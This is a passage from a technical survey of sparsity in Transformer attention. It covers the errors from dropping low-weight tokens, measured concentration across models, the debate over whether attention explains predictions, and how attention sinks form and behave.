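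The evidence is mixed on how well the normal model fits trained networks. *Spark Transformer* (2025), which trains models to keep only their highest scores, reports that the scores before softmax are close to normal. Yang and Li found that the token vectors inside three trained models had heavier tails than a normal distribution and varied mainly along 43 to 182 of their 2,880 or 4,096 directions. The 61% therefore shows that coverage can't be inferred from a count, but it is a poor estimate of what real heads do.

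### What the omitted tokens would have added

Now suppose a few tokens do hold most of the weight. Let $S$ be the tokens that a method keeps and $p$ their share of the weight. Write $o$ for the full output, $\tilde o_S$ for the output after rescaling the kept weights to sum to 1, and $\bar v$ for the weighted average value of the omitted tokens. Splitting the sum into kept and omitted parts gives

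$$o = p\,\tilde o_S + (1-p)\,\bar v, \qquad \tilde o_S - o = (1-p)\,(\tilde o_S - \bar v).$$

If the kept weights are rescaled to sum to one, the error is the omitted weight multiplied by the difference between the average contributions of the kept and omitted tokens. Coverage $p$ determines the omitted weight, $1-p$, but not this difference. Without rescaling, the error is the omitted weighted sum, $(1-p)\,\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the average contribution of the omitted tokens.

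For example, one kept token might have a weight of 0.9 and a value of 1, while 1,000 omitted tokens have a weight of 0.0001 each.

| Values of the 1,000 omitted tokens | Full output | Error with rescaling | Error without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Half 1, half −1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The attention map is the same in all three cases. When the omitted values agree with the kept one, rescaling the kept weight recovers the output exactly. When they all point in the opposite direction to the kept one, 1,000 individually negligible weights add up to an error of a quarter of the output. When they cancel, omitting them causes no error, but rescaling the kept weight does.

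Dropping tokens with low attention weight causes a larger relative error when the heavily weighted tokens have small values. Suppose one token has 99% of the weight and a value of 0.01, and the other tokens' values average 1. The full output is 0.0199, and about half of it comes from the 1% of the weight that nearly any pruning rule would drop.

Taghavi and colleagues found the same thing in Cosmos3-Nano, another video model. They compared two heads in the same layer, on the same input and at the same generation step. The shares of the weight the two heads retained differed by only 0.006 percentage points, but the 99th-percentile error over queries, relative to the full output, was 6.4 times larger in one head than in the other.

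Across the four models, a method that computed 22% of the query–key pairs had an average relative error of between 9% and 79%. A linear correction, fitted to the exact outputs of 64 queries per head and applied to all the others, reduced the average error to between 3% and 8%, with some help from a better grouping of the tokens. The omitted tokens clearly affected the outputs, but much of their combined effect could be predicted from the sparse output. A head can therefore be approximated with little computation even when the omitted tokens matter.

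Yang and Li ran a related test on five language models, keeping 64 tokens out of about 4,000. Adding back the true omitted sum restores the output exactly, as the identity requires. Adding a random vector of the same length made the error 1.41 times as large as it was with no correction, as expected when two equally long vectors are at right angles. Adding the omitted sum from a different document made it 1.44 times as large. The small weights' contribution therefore depends on the text, and a fixed correction would not replace it.

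Other methods don't discard the small weights. *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) estimates the full output from a random sample of tokens, giving more weight to tokens that were less likely to be drawn. Selecting only the highest-scoring tokens is also difficult. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) proves, under assumptions from complexity theory, that no fast algorithm can find a small set of tokens with substantial weight for every input, even when the weights are highly concentrated and the algorithm has preprocessed the text. This is a worst-case result, so particular texts may be easier. But even when one weight dominates a row, the head may not have been able to find that token without comparing it with the rest.

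### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about what attention weights mean before most of this work on long inputs. The survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives a common interpretation, that each weight is the probability that its token is the most relevant one. This is exactly right for the ideal head in Duranthon and colleagues' version of single-location regression, but it is not guaranteed for a trained head.

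*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this reading. In recurrent networks with an attention layer, on tasks such as text classification and question answering, the attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of how much each word influenced the prediction. For many inputs, a very different set of weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. The identity above suggests why. A recurrent network's vector for each word already contains information about neighbouring words, so the values can be similar, and averages of similar values hardly depend on the weights.

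Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, whereas a real model must produce all its weights with one set of parameters. When they trained whole models to predict the same labels with different attention, the new weights were less useful to a simpler classifier that saw each word without context. They also found that uniform weights did about as well as learned ones on some of the datasets, so those datasets couldn't show whether attention mattered. In their view, whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation.

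Both papers are about how a network reaches its prediction, whereas the sparse-token assumption is about how many words the correct label depends on.

### What a defender can answer

A defender of sparse-token theory can accept the arithmetic and still dispute how often it matters. If a row loses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its weight and no value is longer than $B$, the output changes by at most $2B\varepsilon$. *MoSAR* (Paolicelli, Martina and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any choice of kept tokens, and *SSA* (2025) also finds that the error grows linearly with the dropped weight. With 99% coverage, the output changes by at most 2% of the length of the longest value. High coverage therefore protects the output unless the output is much shorter than the values, as it is when the main token's value is tiny or the large contributions cancel. But this defence needs coverage close to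 100%, and a count of large weights doesn't show whether a row has it. Paolicelli and colleagues present their result as conditional, and they doubt that one rule for choosing which tokens to keep could suit all of language.

A defender of the sparse-token assumption can also object that independent normal scores don't describe a working head. In that model no token is relevant, and the highest score is high only by chance. Single-location regression instead assumes that one token stands out because of what it contains. If that token's score exceeds the others by well over $\log L$, the head gives it nearly all the weight, and count and coverage agree. Which description fits trained models is an empirical question. The score spreads in Gemma suggest that an average head has no such token in a text of thousands of tokens, though the heads with the widest spreads could have one.

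The strongest reply is that the sparse-token assumption is about the task rather than the attention map. When the signal is weak, even the ideal head in Duranthon and colleagues' model spreads its weight widely, although one token determines the label. The sparsity of an attention map therefore does not establish how many tokens the task depends on. Yang and Li's argument, which concerns compressing the memory of language models, removes a reason to believe the assumption but is not evidence that it is false. They also describe a model task with one informative token where dropping the small weights improves the answer, because those weights contribute only noise.

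A defender of the sparse-token assumption who relies on this reply can't also cite concentrated attention as support, because if the reply is right, attention maps aren't evidence about tasks either way. The defender has to argue from the tasks themselves, as Marion and colleagues do in part. Their example of a sentence whose label flips when "good" becomes "awful" doesn't involve an attention map, so the objections in this section don't apply to it.

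## How concentrated attention is in trained models

A trained head could resemble either extreme from the previous section, with one token scoring far above the rest or with normally distributed scores that produce thousands of modest weights. Researchers have measured attention maps since 2019, but few of their numbers are directly comparable because they used different models, text lengths and metrics.

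### Early measurements

The first influential evidence came from inspecting attention maps. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) trained a 128-layer Transformer with full attention to generate small images one colour value at a time, and examined where its layers attended before designing an architecture that attends to fewer tokens. Many early layers attended mainly to neighbouring pixels. Layers 19 and 20 split their attention between the image's rows and columns. In the second half of the network, a typical layer had visible weights in only a few places, and only for particular inputs. Several layers, however, attended to the whole image in patterns that depended on its content.

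The entmax function can give attention weights of exactly zero, so a head's sparsity can be measured without choosing a threshold. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia and colleagues let every head of a translation model learn its own $\alpha$, the parameter that moves entmax from dense softmax towards sparser functions. Heads in the same model learned different values, which formed two clusters in the encoder and one in the decoder's self-attention.

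Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, studied ordinary softmax models and counted how many of the largest weights in a row add up to half the total. In most heads of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the average was below ten, and the results for BERT were similar. Both models read at most 512 tokens, so ten tokens are about 2% of the maximum input. Half the total is a much lower threshold than 90%, though.

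The heads also varied widely. In most of them, the weights followed a roughly lognormal distribution, with many small values and a long tail of larger ones. In one RoBERTa head, however, 96% of rows had more than 90% of their weights below 10⁻⁸. The largest weight in a row of 512 tokens is at least 1/512, so the tokens with weights below 10⁻⁸ must have had scores at least 12 points below the highest. That gap is more than twice the average spread in Gemma 2B.

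Ji and colleagues also set small attention weights to zero without retraining. Removing more than 80% of the weights lowered performance by 0.1% to 1.3%, with the largest losses on sentiment analysis. A threshold of 0.001 removed about 80%. In a row of 400 tokens, that would be 320 weights, which together hold at most 32% of the total attention and usually much less. The experiment shows that these models tolerate the removal on the tasks tested, but it doesn't measure how much of the total attention was removed.

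### Rows of up to a thousand tokens

Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, directly measured the attention weight lost in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, when only 32 tokens are kept in each row of 1,024. They chose the 32 tokens in three ways and averaged over all 144 heads and eight encyclopedia texts.

| Tokens kept | Share of the weight missed |
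|---|---|
| The 32 with the largest weights | 20% |
| A local window of 32 | 63% |
| 32 at random | 97% |

The last figure is only a baseline for the others, because a random 32 of 1,024 tokens hold 3.1% of the weight on average, whatever the attention map looks like. The window held 37% of the weight, about twelve times its share under uniform attention, so GPT-2 attends strongly to nearby words. The 32 largest weights held 80%, and at least 43 percentage points of that must have been on tokens outside the window.

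These rows are much more concentrated than those in the normal model with a standard deviation of 1, where the 32 highest-scoring of 1,024 tokens hold only about 19% of the weight. For those tokens to hold 80%, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 2.7, and the other tokens would still hold a substantial 20%.

The average also hides differences between rows. Fan and Tan prove that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between a full row and its shortened version depends only on the missing share $m$:

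$$D(m) = \log 2 + \frac{1-m}{2}\log(1-m) - \frac{2-m}{2}\log(2-m).$$

This function curves upward, so for a given average missing share, the average divergence is higher when the share varies between rows. If every row had missed 20.2%, the divergence would have been 0.076. The measured average was 0.086, which implies that the missing share had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 across rows. Some rows must have lost almost nothing and others 40% or more.

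Fan and Tan repeated the measurement on shorter rows, keeping the square root of the length each time. With 64 tokens, the eight largest weights missed 17% of the attention. With 1,024 tokens, the 32 largest weights kept nearly the same share. As texts get longer, covering a similar share of GPT-2's attention therefore takes a smaller fraction of the tokens but a larger number of them. Whether this counts as increasing or decreasing sparsity depends on which quantity matters.

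Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of High Dimensionality Issue in Transformer for Long-context Modeling*, conclude that attention becomes sparser with length, but this follows largely from their test, whose threshold falls as rows get longer. They call a row of length $L$ sparse at rate $\rho$ if at least one weight exceeds $1/(L\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.02$, the threshold is 0.5 in a row of 100 tokens, 0.125 in a row of 400 and 0.05 in a row of 1,000, always 50 times the average weight. A head whose largest weight was always 0.13 would fail the test at 100 tokens and pass it at 400.

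Zhang and colleagues applied the test to 100 web texts, using one head in each of layers 24 and 30 of Llama 2 7B. Nearly all rows of about 400 tokens or more passed, and in Qwen2.5-7B the threshold was about 300. A row with 13% of its weight on one token and the rest spread evenly over 399 others would also pass. They therefore establish that these heads usually have one weight far above the average, which a single attention sink could produce. The sample was also small, at two of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads.

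### Differences between layers and heads

The clearest pattern across layers is a dense first layer. In RoBERTa, seven of the twelve first-layer heads needed more than ten tokens on average to reach half the attention weight. The number fell in the middle layers and rose again in the last two. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in a version trained further to answer questions about short passages. *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a "very dense" first layer in Llama-3.1-8B, a much newer and larger model. This may be because the first layer's vectors don't yet contain any context that could single out a few tokens.

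Wang and colleagues also compared heads, using a text of about 8,000 tokens in which the model had to find a planted fact. For each head, they took the 1,024 tokens with the largest weights and measured the total weight that each other head gave to those tokens. Under uniform attention, this total would have been about one eighth. In the layers after the first, it was mostly very high. They then ranked the tokens by their average weight over all heads. This shared ranking captured the weight of individual heads almost as well as each head's own ranking did. Some heads gave nearly all their weight to the first tokens in the shared ranking, while others gave considerable weight to tokens much further down. In this text, heads therefore differed more in how many tokens they used than in which tokens they preferred.

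The overlap is less striking given that 1,024 tokens are an eighth of the text. Attention sinks attract weight in many heads, so part of the agreement may come from tokens that contribute little. Agreement between heads also doesn't imply agreement between queries, and Taghavi and colleagues found that queries differ in video models. Agreement between heads varies by model too. To estimate where all heads would attend, Wang and colleagues needed only one averaged head in Llama-3.1-8B but used four in Qwen2.5-7B.

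One method divides a long text into blocks and roughly estimates how many blocks each attention head needs to cover a chosen share of its weight. It then computes attention only for that many blocks.

| Model | Blocks kept for 90% of the weight | Blocks kept for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 39% |

These averages cover texts from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and give long texts more influence. They probably overstate what a single query needs, because a block with one important token counts in full, the estimate averages over several queries, and the method always keeps at least 2,048 tokens. Still, a fifth of a 128,000-token text is about 25,000 tokens.

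Yang and Li counted the attention weights larger than a tenth of the largest one in five language models, on texts from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Heads they classed as concentrated or as attending to sinks typically had between one and seven such weights. In Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, which have more dense heads, the typical number was 12 to 19 at the longest lengths. The count grew more slowly than the text length in 96% to 99.9% of the heads they could follow over at least three lengths.

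By this measure, nearly every head is extremely sparse, although the counted tokens may hold little of the total weight.

### How length changes the picture

Yang and Li fitted curves to texts of 4,000 tokens. The curves described real structure at that length but mispredicted the coverage at 128,000 tokens by a factor of more than 1.5. In five of six models, the curves' error at 4,000 tokens was between 0.37 and 0.58, compared with 0.58 to 1.19 for a control that shuffled the data within each head. The exception was GPT-OSS, with 0.49 against 0.46 for the control. The curves didn't fit the longer texts because the largest weight in a row changes with length, which changes the coverage even when the number of weights near the largest stays small. A measurement of concentration therefore applies only to the length at which it was made.

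The length of the texts used in *training* has a separate effect. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, using the same total computation for each model. On the same held-out texts of 8,192 tokens, models trained on longer sequences had a larger share of attention weights below 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001.

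The first of these thresholds, 0.001, is too high for texts of this length, since even uniform weights fall below it in all but the shortest rows. The formula as printed also divides by all $L^2$ entries of the map, half of which are zero because the model masks later tokens. A network that spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could see would therefore count as 99% sparse at 0.001 and 50% sparse at the two lower thresholds. These artefacts affect the measured sparsity but not the ranking of models, because they are the same for every model measured at one length.

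Two further results of Muhtar and colleagues support the ranking. The entropy of the rows, to which masked tokens contribute nothing, also fell as the training sequences got longer. The pattern also held on texts of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The longest texts were far longer than any sequence used to train the short-sequence models, which might have disrupted their attention, but at 512 tokens only the model trained on 256 was beyond its training length.

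Muhtar and colleagues attribute the effect partly to softmax, which they expect to give more peaked rows over longer sequences. But for fixed scores, adding tokens makes the rows less peaked. More likely, training on longer sequences makes a model learn larger score gaps, because the tokens it needs must outweigh more of the others.

The model with the most concentrated attention did not have the lowest prediction error. Perplexity, a measure of that error where lower is better, fell from 18.5 for models trained on sequences of 256 tokens to 14.5 for those trained on 2,048 and 4,096. It rose to 16.3 at 8,192, where attention was most concentrated. The models trained on longer sequences also took fewer training steps, so the rise may not be due to their attention.

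### Why some call softmax sparse and others call it too dense

Two groups of papers describe softmax attention in opposite terms. Work on faster inference usually assumes that it is sparse. *CSAttention* (Song, Peng et al., 2026) calls attention in long texts "effectively sparse", with most weights near zero and a small fraction of tokens carrying significant weight. It cites earlier papers for this claim and proposes a method that keeps about 5% of the tokens. Work on generalising to longer texts treats attention as too spread out. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) argues that softmax spreads weight over uninformative tokens and that this gets worse with length.

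Vasylenko and colleagues define the problem, dispersion, using entropy. The entropy $H$ of a row of $L$ tokens is at most $\log L$, the value for uniform attention. A function shows complete dispersion if $H/\log L$ approaches 1 as the row grows, for any scores within fixed bounds. They prove that softmax does. The next table applies both descriptions to the row in which one token leads all the others by 5 points.

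| Tokens in the row | Weights above a tenth of the largest | Tokens for half the weight | Entropy divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 427 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4,927 | 0.99 |

With 10,000 tokens, attention looks extremely sparse by the count but almost uniform by entropy. Both descriptions are correct. Research on inference compares tokens to find which ones a model could skip, while research on dispersion sums the small weights to determine whether they outweigh the large one.

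Entmax can avoid dispersion because it can give tokens exactly zero weight. Under softmax, any added token takes some weight from every other token, however low its score. Under entmax, an added token that scores below the cut-off takes none, so the existing weights can stay unchanged. If the number of tokens with nonzero weight grows like $L^\beta$ with $\beta < 1$, the entropy is at most a fraction $\beta$ of its maximum in the limit. Without that condition, entmax can still disperse, for example when all scores are equal and every token gets the same weight, as under softmax.

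Entmax can also drop too much. If scores are random, their range widens as the row grows, roughly like $\sqrt{\log L}$, so a fixed version of entmax discards an ever larger share of the tokens, including ones that matter. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by

$$\delta + \beta(\log L)^{\gamma},$$

where the model learns the parameters separately for each head. A negative $\gamma$ counteracts the widening range. In a language model with 120 million parameters, trained on five billion tokens, the heads learned clearly different multipliers. For many heads a plain logarithm, as in Nakanishi's proposal, fitted these multipliers poorly, and adding the power $\gamma$ improved the fit. So even a model that can adjust its own concentration doesn't adopt one rule for all heads.

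The evidence that softmax is too dense comes mainly from tests on texts longer than those used in training. On a task that requires looking up stored associations, the adjustable entmax model reached 95.3% accuracy on sequences of 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of 64. Yang and Li found a more modest benefit in models trained with entmax. It was clear at four and eight times the training length, but at 16 and 32 times the confidence intervals for the benefit included zero.

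Whether attention is too spread out also depends on the task. Looking up an association requires only a few tokens, so any weight on the others is noise. If the task were to average all the tokens, the same spread of weight would be right. Calling softmax too dense therefore assumes a task with few relevant tokens, which is the sparse-token assumption. The dispersion literature starts from such tasks and finds that attention is less concentrated than they need, rather than inferring the assumption from attention maps.

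### What the measurements cover

Count sparsity has the broadest support. Yang and Li found it in nearly every head they followed in current language models, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Coverage sparsity has less support, and the evidence depends on what share of the attention weight must be covered. Fewer than ten tokens usually hold half the weight in BERT-sized models, 32 of 1,024 hold 80% in GPT-2, and estimates for 90% in long texts reach a fifth or a quarter of all blocks. First layers are dense, neighbouring heads can differ greatly, and figures from short texts don't apply to long ones. All of these figures measure attention weight, some of which may fall on tokens that contribute little.

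## Attention sinks: large weights on uninformative tokens

In many heads, much of the concentrated weight falls on a token with almost no meaning, such as a punctuation mark, a separator or the first token in the text. Such a head often adds almost nothing, so a large weight is not reliable evidence that the head has found an important word.

### From BERT's separators to the first token

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Each input held two paragraphs, each followed by a separator token. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. Under uniform attention, the two separators in a 128-token input would get about 1.6%.

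Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to a separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, which a head performs when its job doesn't apply. In one head, for example, the object of a verb attends to the verb, correctly in 87% of cases, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. Consistent with this, small changes to the weight on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions from layer 5 onwards. The separators are less likely to be collecting information about the passage for other heads to read, because they would then spread their attention over the passage, and more than 90% of it stayed on separators.

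*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed how a token can get half the attention weight and still add little to the output. A head sums the vectors $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, so the size of a token's contribution is its weight times the length of $f(x_j)$. For BERT's separator tokens, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Separators tended to have short vectors where they got large weights, and their total contribution was small. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75) but got nearly the same weights as common ones (0.06). Neither effect is visible in an attention map, which shows only the weights.

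In models that write text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token's weight, averaged over the rows of the attention matrix, exceeds 0.3. Uniform attention would give about 0.07 on the paper's 64-token inputs. By this test, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in Llama 3 8B had a sink. With random strings of tokens, the figure for Llama 3 8B was still 91%, so the sink doesn't depend on what the text means.

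### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head still outputs a weighted average of value vectors when no token is relevant. The head can keep this output small by giving nearly all the weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero. This is simpler than making the value vectors cancel in every text.

Suppose a row has 999 ordinary tokens, each with a value of 1, and one sink with a value of 0.01. The sink has a score of 10 and the ordinary tokens have a score of 0. Sometimes one of the 999 is relevant, and then it has a value of 5 and a score of 15.

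| Row | Weight on the sink | Weight on the relevant token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, sink removed | – | – | 1.00 |
| Nothing relevant, sink present | 0.957 | – | 0.05 |
| One relevant token, sink present | 0.007 | 0.993 | 4.97 |

The sink cuts the unwanted output by 95% and hardly disturbs the wanted one.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a strongly concentrated head can be silent only in this way. Let a sink $s$ hold at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, let the head's output have length at most $\delta$, and let no value be longer than $V_{\max}$. The sink's part of the output is the whole output minus the other tokens' part, so its length is at most $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$. Dividing by the sink's weight gives

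$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If the sink has 95% of the attention weight, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.105.

The lemma applies only to silent heads, and some heads with a sink aren't silent. In DINOv2, a family of vision Transformers, Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink. Some, mostly in early and middle layers, have values less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, in deeper layers, have values of ordinary length and add the same vector to many image patches at once, which the researchers call broadcasting. Setting the short values to zero barely changed the network's final representations, but removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did change them. Judging whether a sink is uninformative therefore requires looking at its value as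 well as its weight.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) shows that some tasks force a softmax model to form an attention sink. In the paper's task, one token in each sequence is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding an empty first token, and at every other position it must output zero. If a single-layer model has a small enough worst-case error, then with high probability nearly all the attention weight at every non-trigger position is on the first token. If some of that weight fell on ordinary tokens, their values would have to be almost zero to keep the output near zero, and then the head couldn't include those tokens in the average at the trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum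 to 1, can solve the task exactly with no weight on the first token.

Sparsemax and entmax don't remove the problem because they can't make a whole row of attention weights zero, as *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) points out.

### How a token becomes a sink

Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters to see when sinks appear. They emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then strengthened, but they didn't appear when there was too little training data. Sinks can also form at later positions. When the training texts always had the same token in second or third place, the sink moved there, and when the first two tokens were random, it moved mostly to the second. The first token is a convenient sink because it can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

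In large models, the sink token usually also has massive activations, meaning that a few entries of its vector are orders of magnitude larger than normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how these lead to sinks. Llama 2 7B has 64 alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. In the fourth, a feed-forward block, certain hidden units multiply two nearly parallel projections of the input. The result is close to the square of the input's component along one direction, so a token aligned with that direction gets enormous values in a few entries. Later blocks add far smaller amounts, and the enormous values stay until a block near the end cancels them.

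Each block rescales a token's vector to a standard length before using it. If a vector has 4,096 entries, three of them 1,000 and the rest about 1, rescaling turns the large entries into about 37 and shrinks the others to about 0.04, so almost nothing that distinguishes one text from another remains. The token's key and value are then nearly the same for every text, and each head can learn a key that most queries match and a value close to zero. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's keys and values are unusually short, but its keys point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

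Massive activations can produce attention sinks, but sinks can form without them. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained. They could also suppress either the activations or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text.

### Learned sinks in place of the first token

If a sink forms because a head needs somewhere to put unwanted attention weight, adding another place for that weight should remove the sink from the first token. Gu and colleagues added a learned key with a value of zero to each head. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to 0%, while 73% of heads had a sink on the added key. The prediction error barely changed.

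The replacement works less well if the added key carries a nonzero value. As Gu and colleagues made this fixed value larger, the sink moved back, until 26% of heads had one on the first token and under 2% on the added key. A key that adds something to every output can't serve as a sink. In a model with one billion parameters, sigmoid attention without normalisation, where the weights need not sum to 1, reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, at a slightly higher prediction error (3.10 against 3.07).

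OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each head a single learned number, the sink logit $b$, in the denominator of softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

This works like an extra token with score $b$ and value zero. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) trained otherwise identical models with and without it.

| Model size | First token, ordinary softmax | First token, with sink logit | Extra token |
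|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 6.0% | 0.5% | 31% |
| 350 million parameters | 11% | 0.7% | 53% |

The extra token takes about five times as much weight as the first token did before. Much of the additional weight came from other tokens with small value vectors. In the ordinary 350-million-parameter model, 46% of each query's attention went to the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors in that head, and the sink logit reduced this to 13%. Counting only the weight on the first token therefore understates how much attention goes to tokens that contribute little. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang found that the extra token received 34% to 48% of the attention.

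### Removing heads and connections

Researchers can also test whether a head is inactive by switching it off. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compares 12 ways of scoring how inactive a head is and finds that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average. Switching them off in specific contexts kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. Scores based on the norm of a head's output detected inactive heads that scores based on attention weights did not, and testing only for first-token sinks failed to detect more than 7% of the inactive heads.

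In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the attention heads that put the most weight on the first token, without retraining.

| Model | Heads removed | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Removing these heads had almost no effect in Gemma. In Llama, accuracy fell moderately, but the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. A competing method that picked heads by their weights and activations reduced Llama's accuracy more (0.572) but raised perplexity only to 10.8. So some heads that mostly attend to the first token must be useful on some texts. Removing the sink token itself does far more harm. Ran-Milo recounts that models fail badly when software for processing long streams of text discards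 the first tokens to save memory, because the heads can no longer put unwanted weight on them.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, removed individual connections instead. They gave each query–key pair a gate that is open or closed, and continued training GPT-2 with a penalty on open gates and a limit on how far its prediction error could rise. Only 0.22% of the connections stayed open, and the error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The sequences had 64 tokens, so on average a head had at most about nine open connections per sequence, and at least 55 of its 64 rows were empty.

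The gated model can leave an attention row empty, which the original GPT-2 could only imitate because an ordinary softmax row can't be empty. The result suggests that in most rows a head adds nothing the model needs. But it doesn't prove that the sinks have disappeared. The method computes softmax over all tokens before closing any gates, so the first token can still draw weight away from the others even when its own connection is closed.

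### Sinks in sparsity measurements

Sinks distort both common measures of concentration. If a sink holds 90% of a row's weight, at most one other token can exceed a tenth of the largest weight, so the number of tokens above that threshold is one or two, however the remaining 10% is distributed.

Coverage can mislead too. Suppose a sink holds a share $\sigma$ of the weight, and a method keeps the sink and enough other tokens to leave out only a share $\eta$. If $\eta < 1-\sigma$, the method keeps a fraction $1 - \eta/(1-\sigma)$ of the non-sink weight. With $\sigma = 0.90$ and 95% coverage, that is only half. If the sink alone holds 95%, the method can stop before it keeps any other token. *CRISP* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "sink-only collapse" and reports that sinks can hold more than 90% of the weight. When texts were divided into blocks of 128 tokens, the block with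 the most weight was the first or the last in 91% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 98% in Qwen2.5-7B. The last block may well be informative, because it holds the most recent words. *CRISP* leaves these two blocks out of the calculation and then keeps each remaining block whose weight is above the average for those blocks.

### An option missing from the theory

An attention row that puts nearly all its weight on a sink is about as sparse as a row can be, but it selects no relevant token. Single-location regression does not include this case, because every sequence contains exactly one relevant token. The sparse averaging tasks also exclude it, since they always list at least one. Barnfield and colleagues' negative inputs contain no relevant token, but their attention head has no way to output nothing for them.

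A small change to single-location regression adds the missing option. Take the spiked variant of Duranthon and colleagues, where the relevant token's score $\chi_\ell$ averages $\sqrt\nu$ and the others' scores average 0. Now let a sequence contain no relevant token with probability $\pi_0$, and let its label then be 0. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction is $\sum_\ell a_\ell z_\ell$, where $z_\ell$ is the label that token $\ell$ would give, and

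$$a_\ell = \frac{e^{\sqrt\nu\,\chi_\ell}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{\sqrt\nu\,\chi_m}}, \qquad b = \log L + \frac{\nu}{2} + \log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}.$$

This is softmax with a sink logit. For 100 tokens, $\nu = 25$ and $\pi_0 = 1/2$, $b$ is about 17. When multiplied by $\sqrt\nu$, the relevant token's score is about 25 and the highest of the others is about 12.5. The extra term therefore usually gets nearly all the weight when no token is relevant and almost none when one is. An ordinary softmax head could match this only if the input contained a token with score $b$ and a value of zero. Trained language models turn the first token into such a token.

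So sinks are consistent with the idea that few tokens matter, since a task with at most one relevant token can produce them. But they make the attention map weaker evidence for that idea, because a large weight may mean that the head found a relevant token or that it found none. The formula also shows that the best sink logit $b$ grows with the logarithm of the length, so a fixed value that suits 100 tokens is about 4.6 too low for 10,000.

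### Sinks as switches

A defender of the selective reading can argue that sinks make attention more selective, because they let a head choose *when* to act. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, develop this argument. If the sink's value is zero, the head's output is

$$o_i = (1 - a_{i,\text{sink}}) \times (\text{weighted average of the other tokens' values}),$$

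so the weight on the sink sets how strongly the head acts. Fu and colleagues compare a layer's heads to a mixture of experts, a design in which a router activates only a few of many sub-networks for each input. For a sink logit, the factor is exactly a sigmoid gate, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also proves:

$$1 - a_{i,\text{sink}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_i - b)}}, \qquad S_i = \log\sum_l e^{s_{il}}.$$

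The head acts when the tokens' combined score $S_i$ exceeds $b$.

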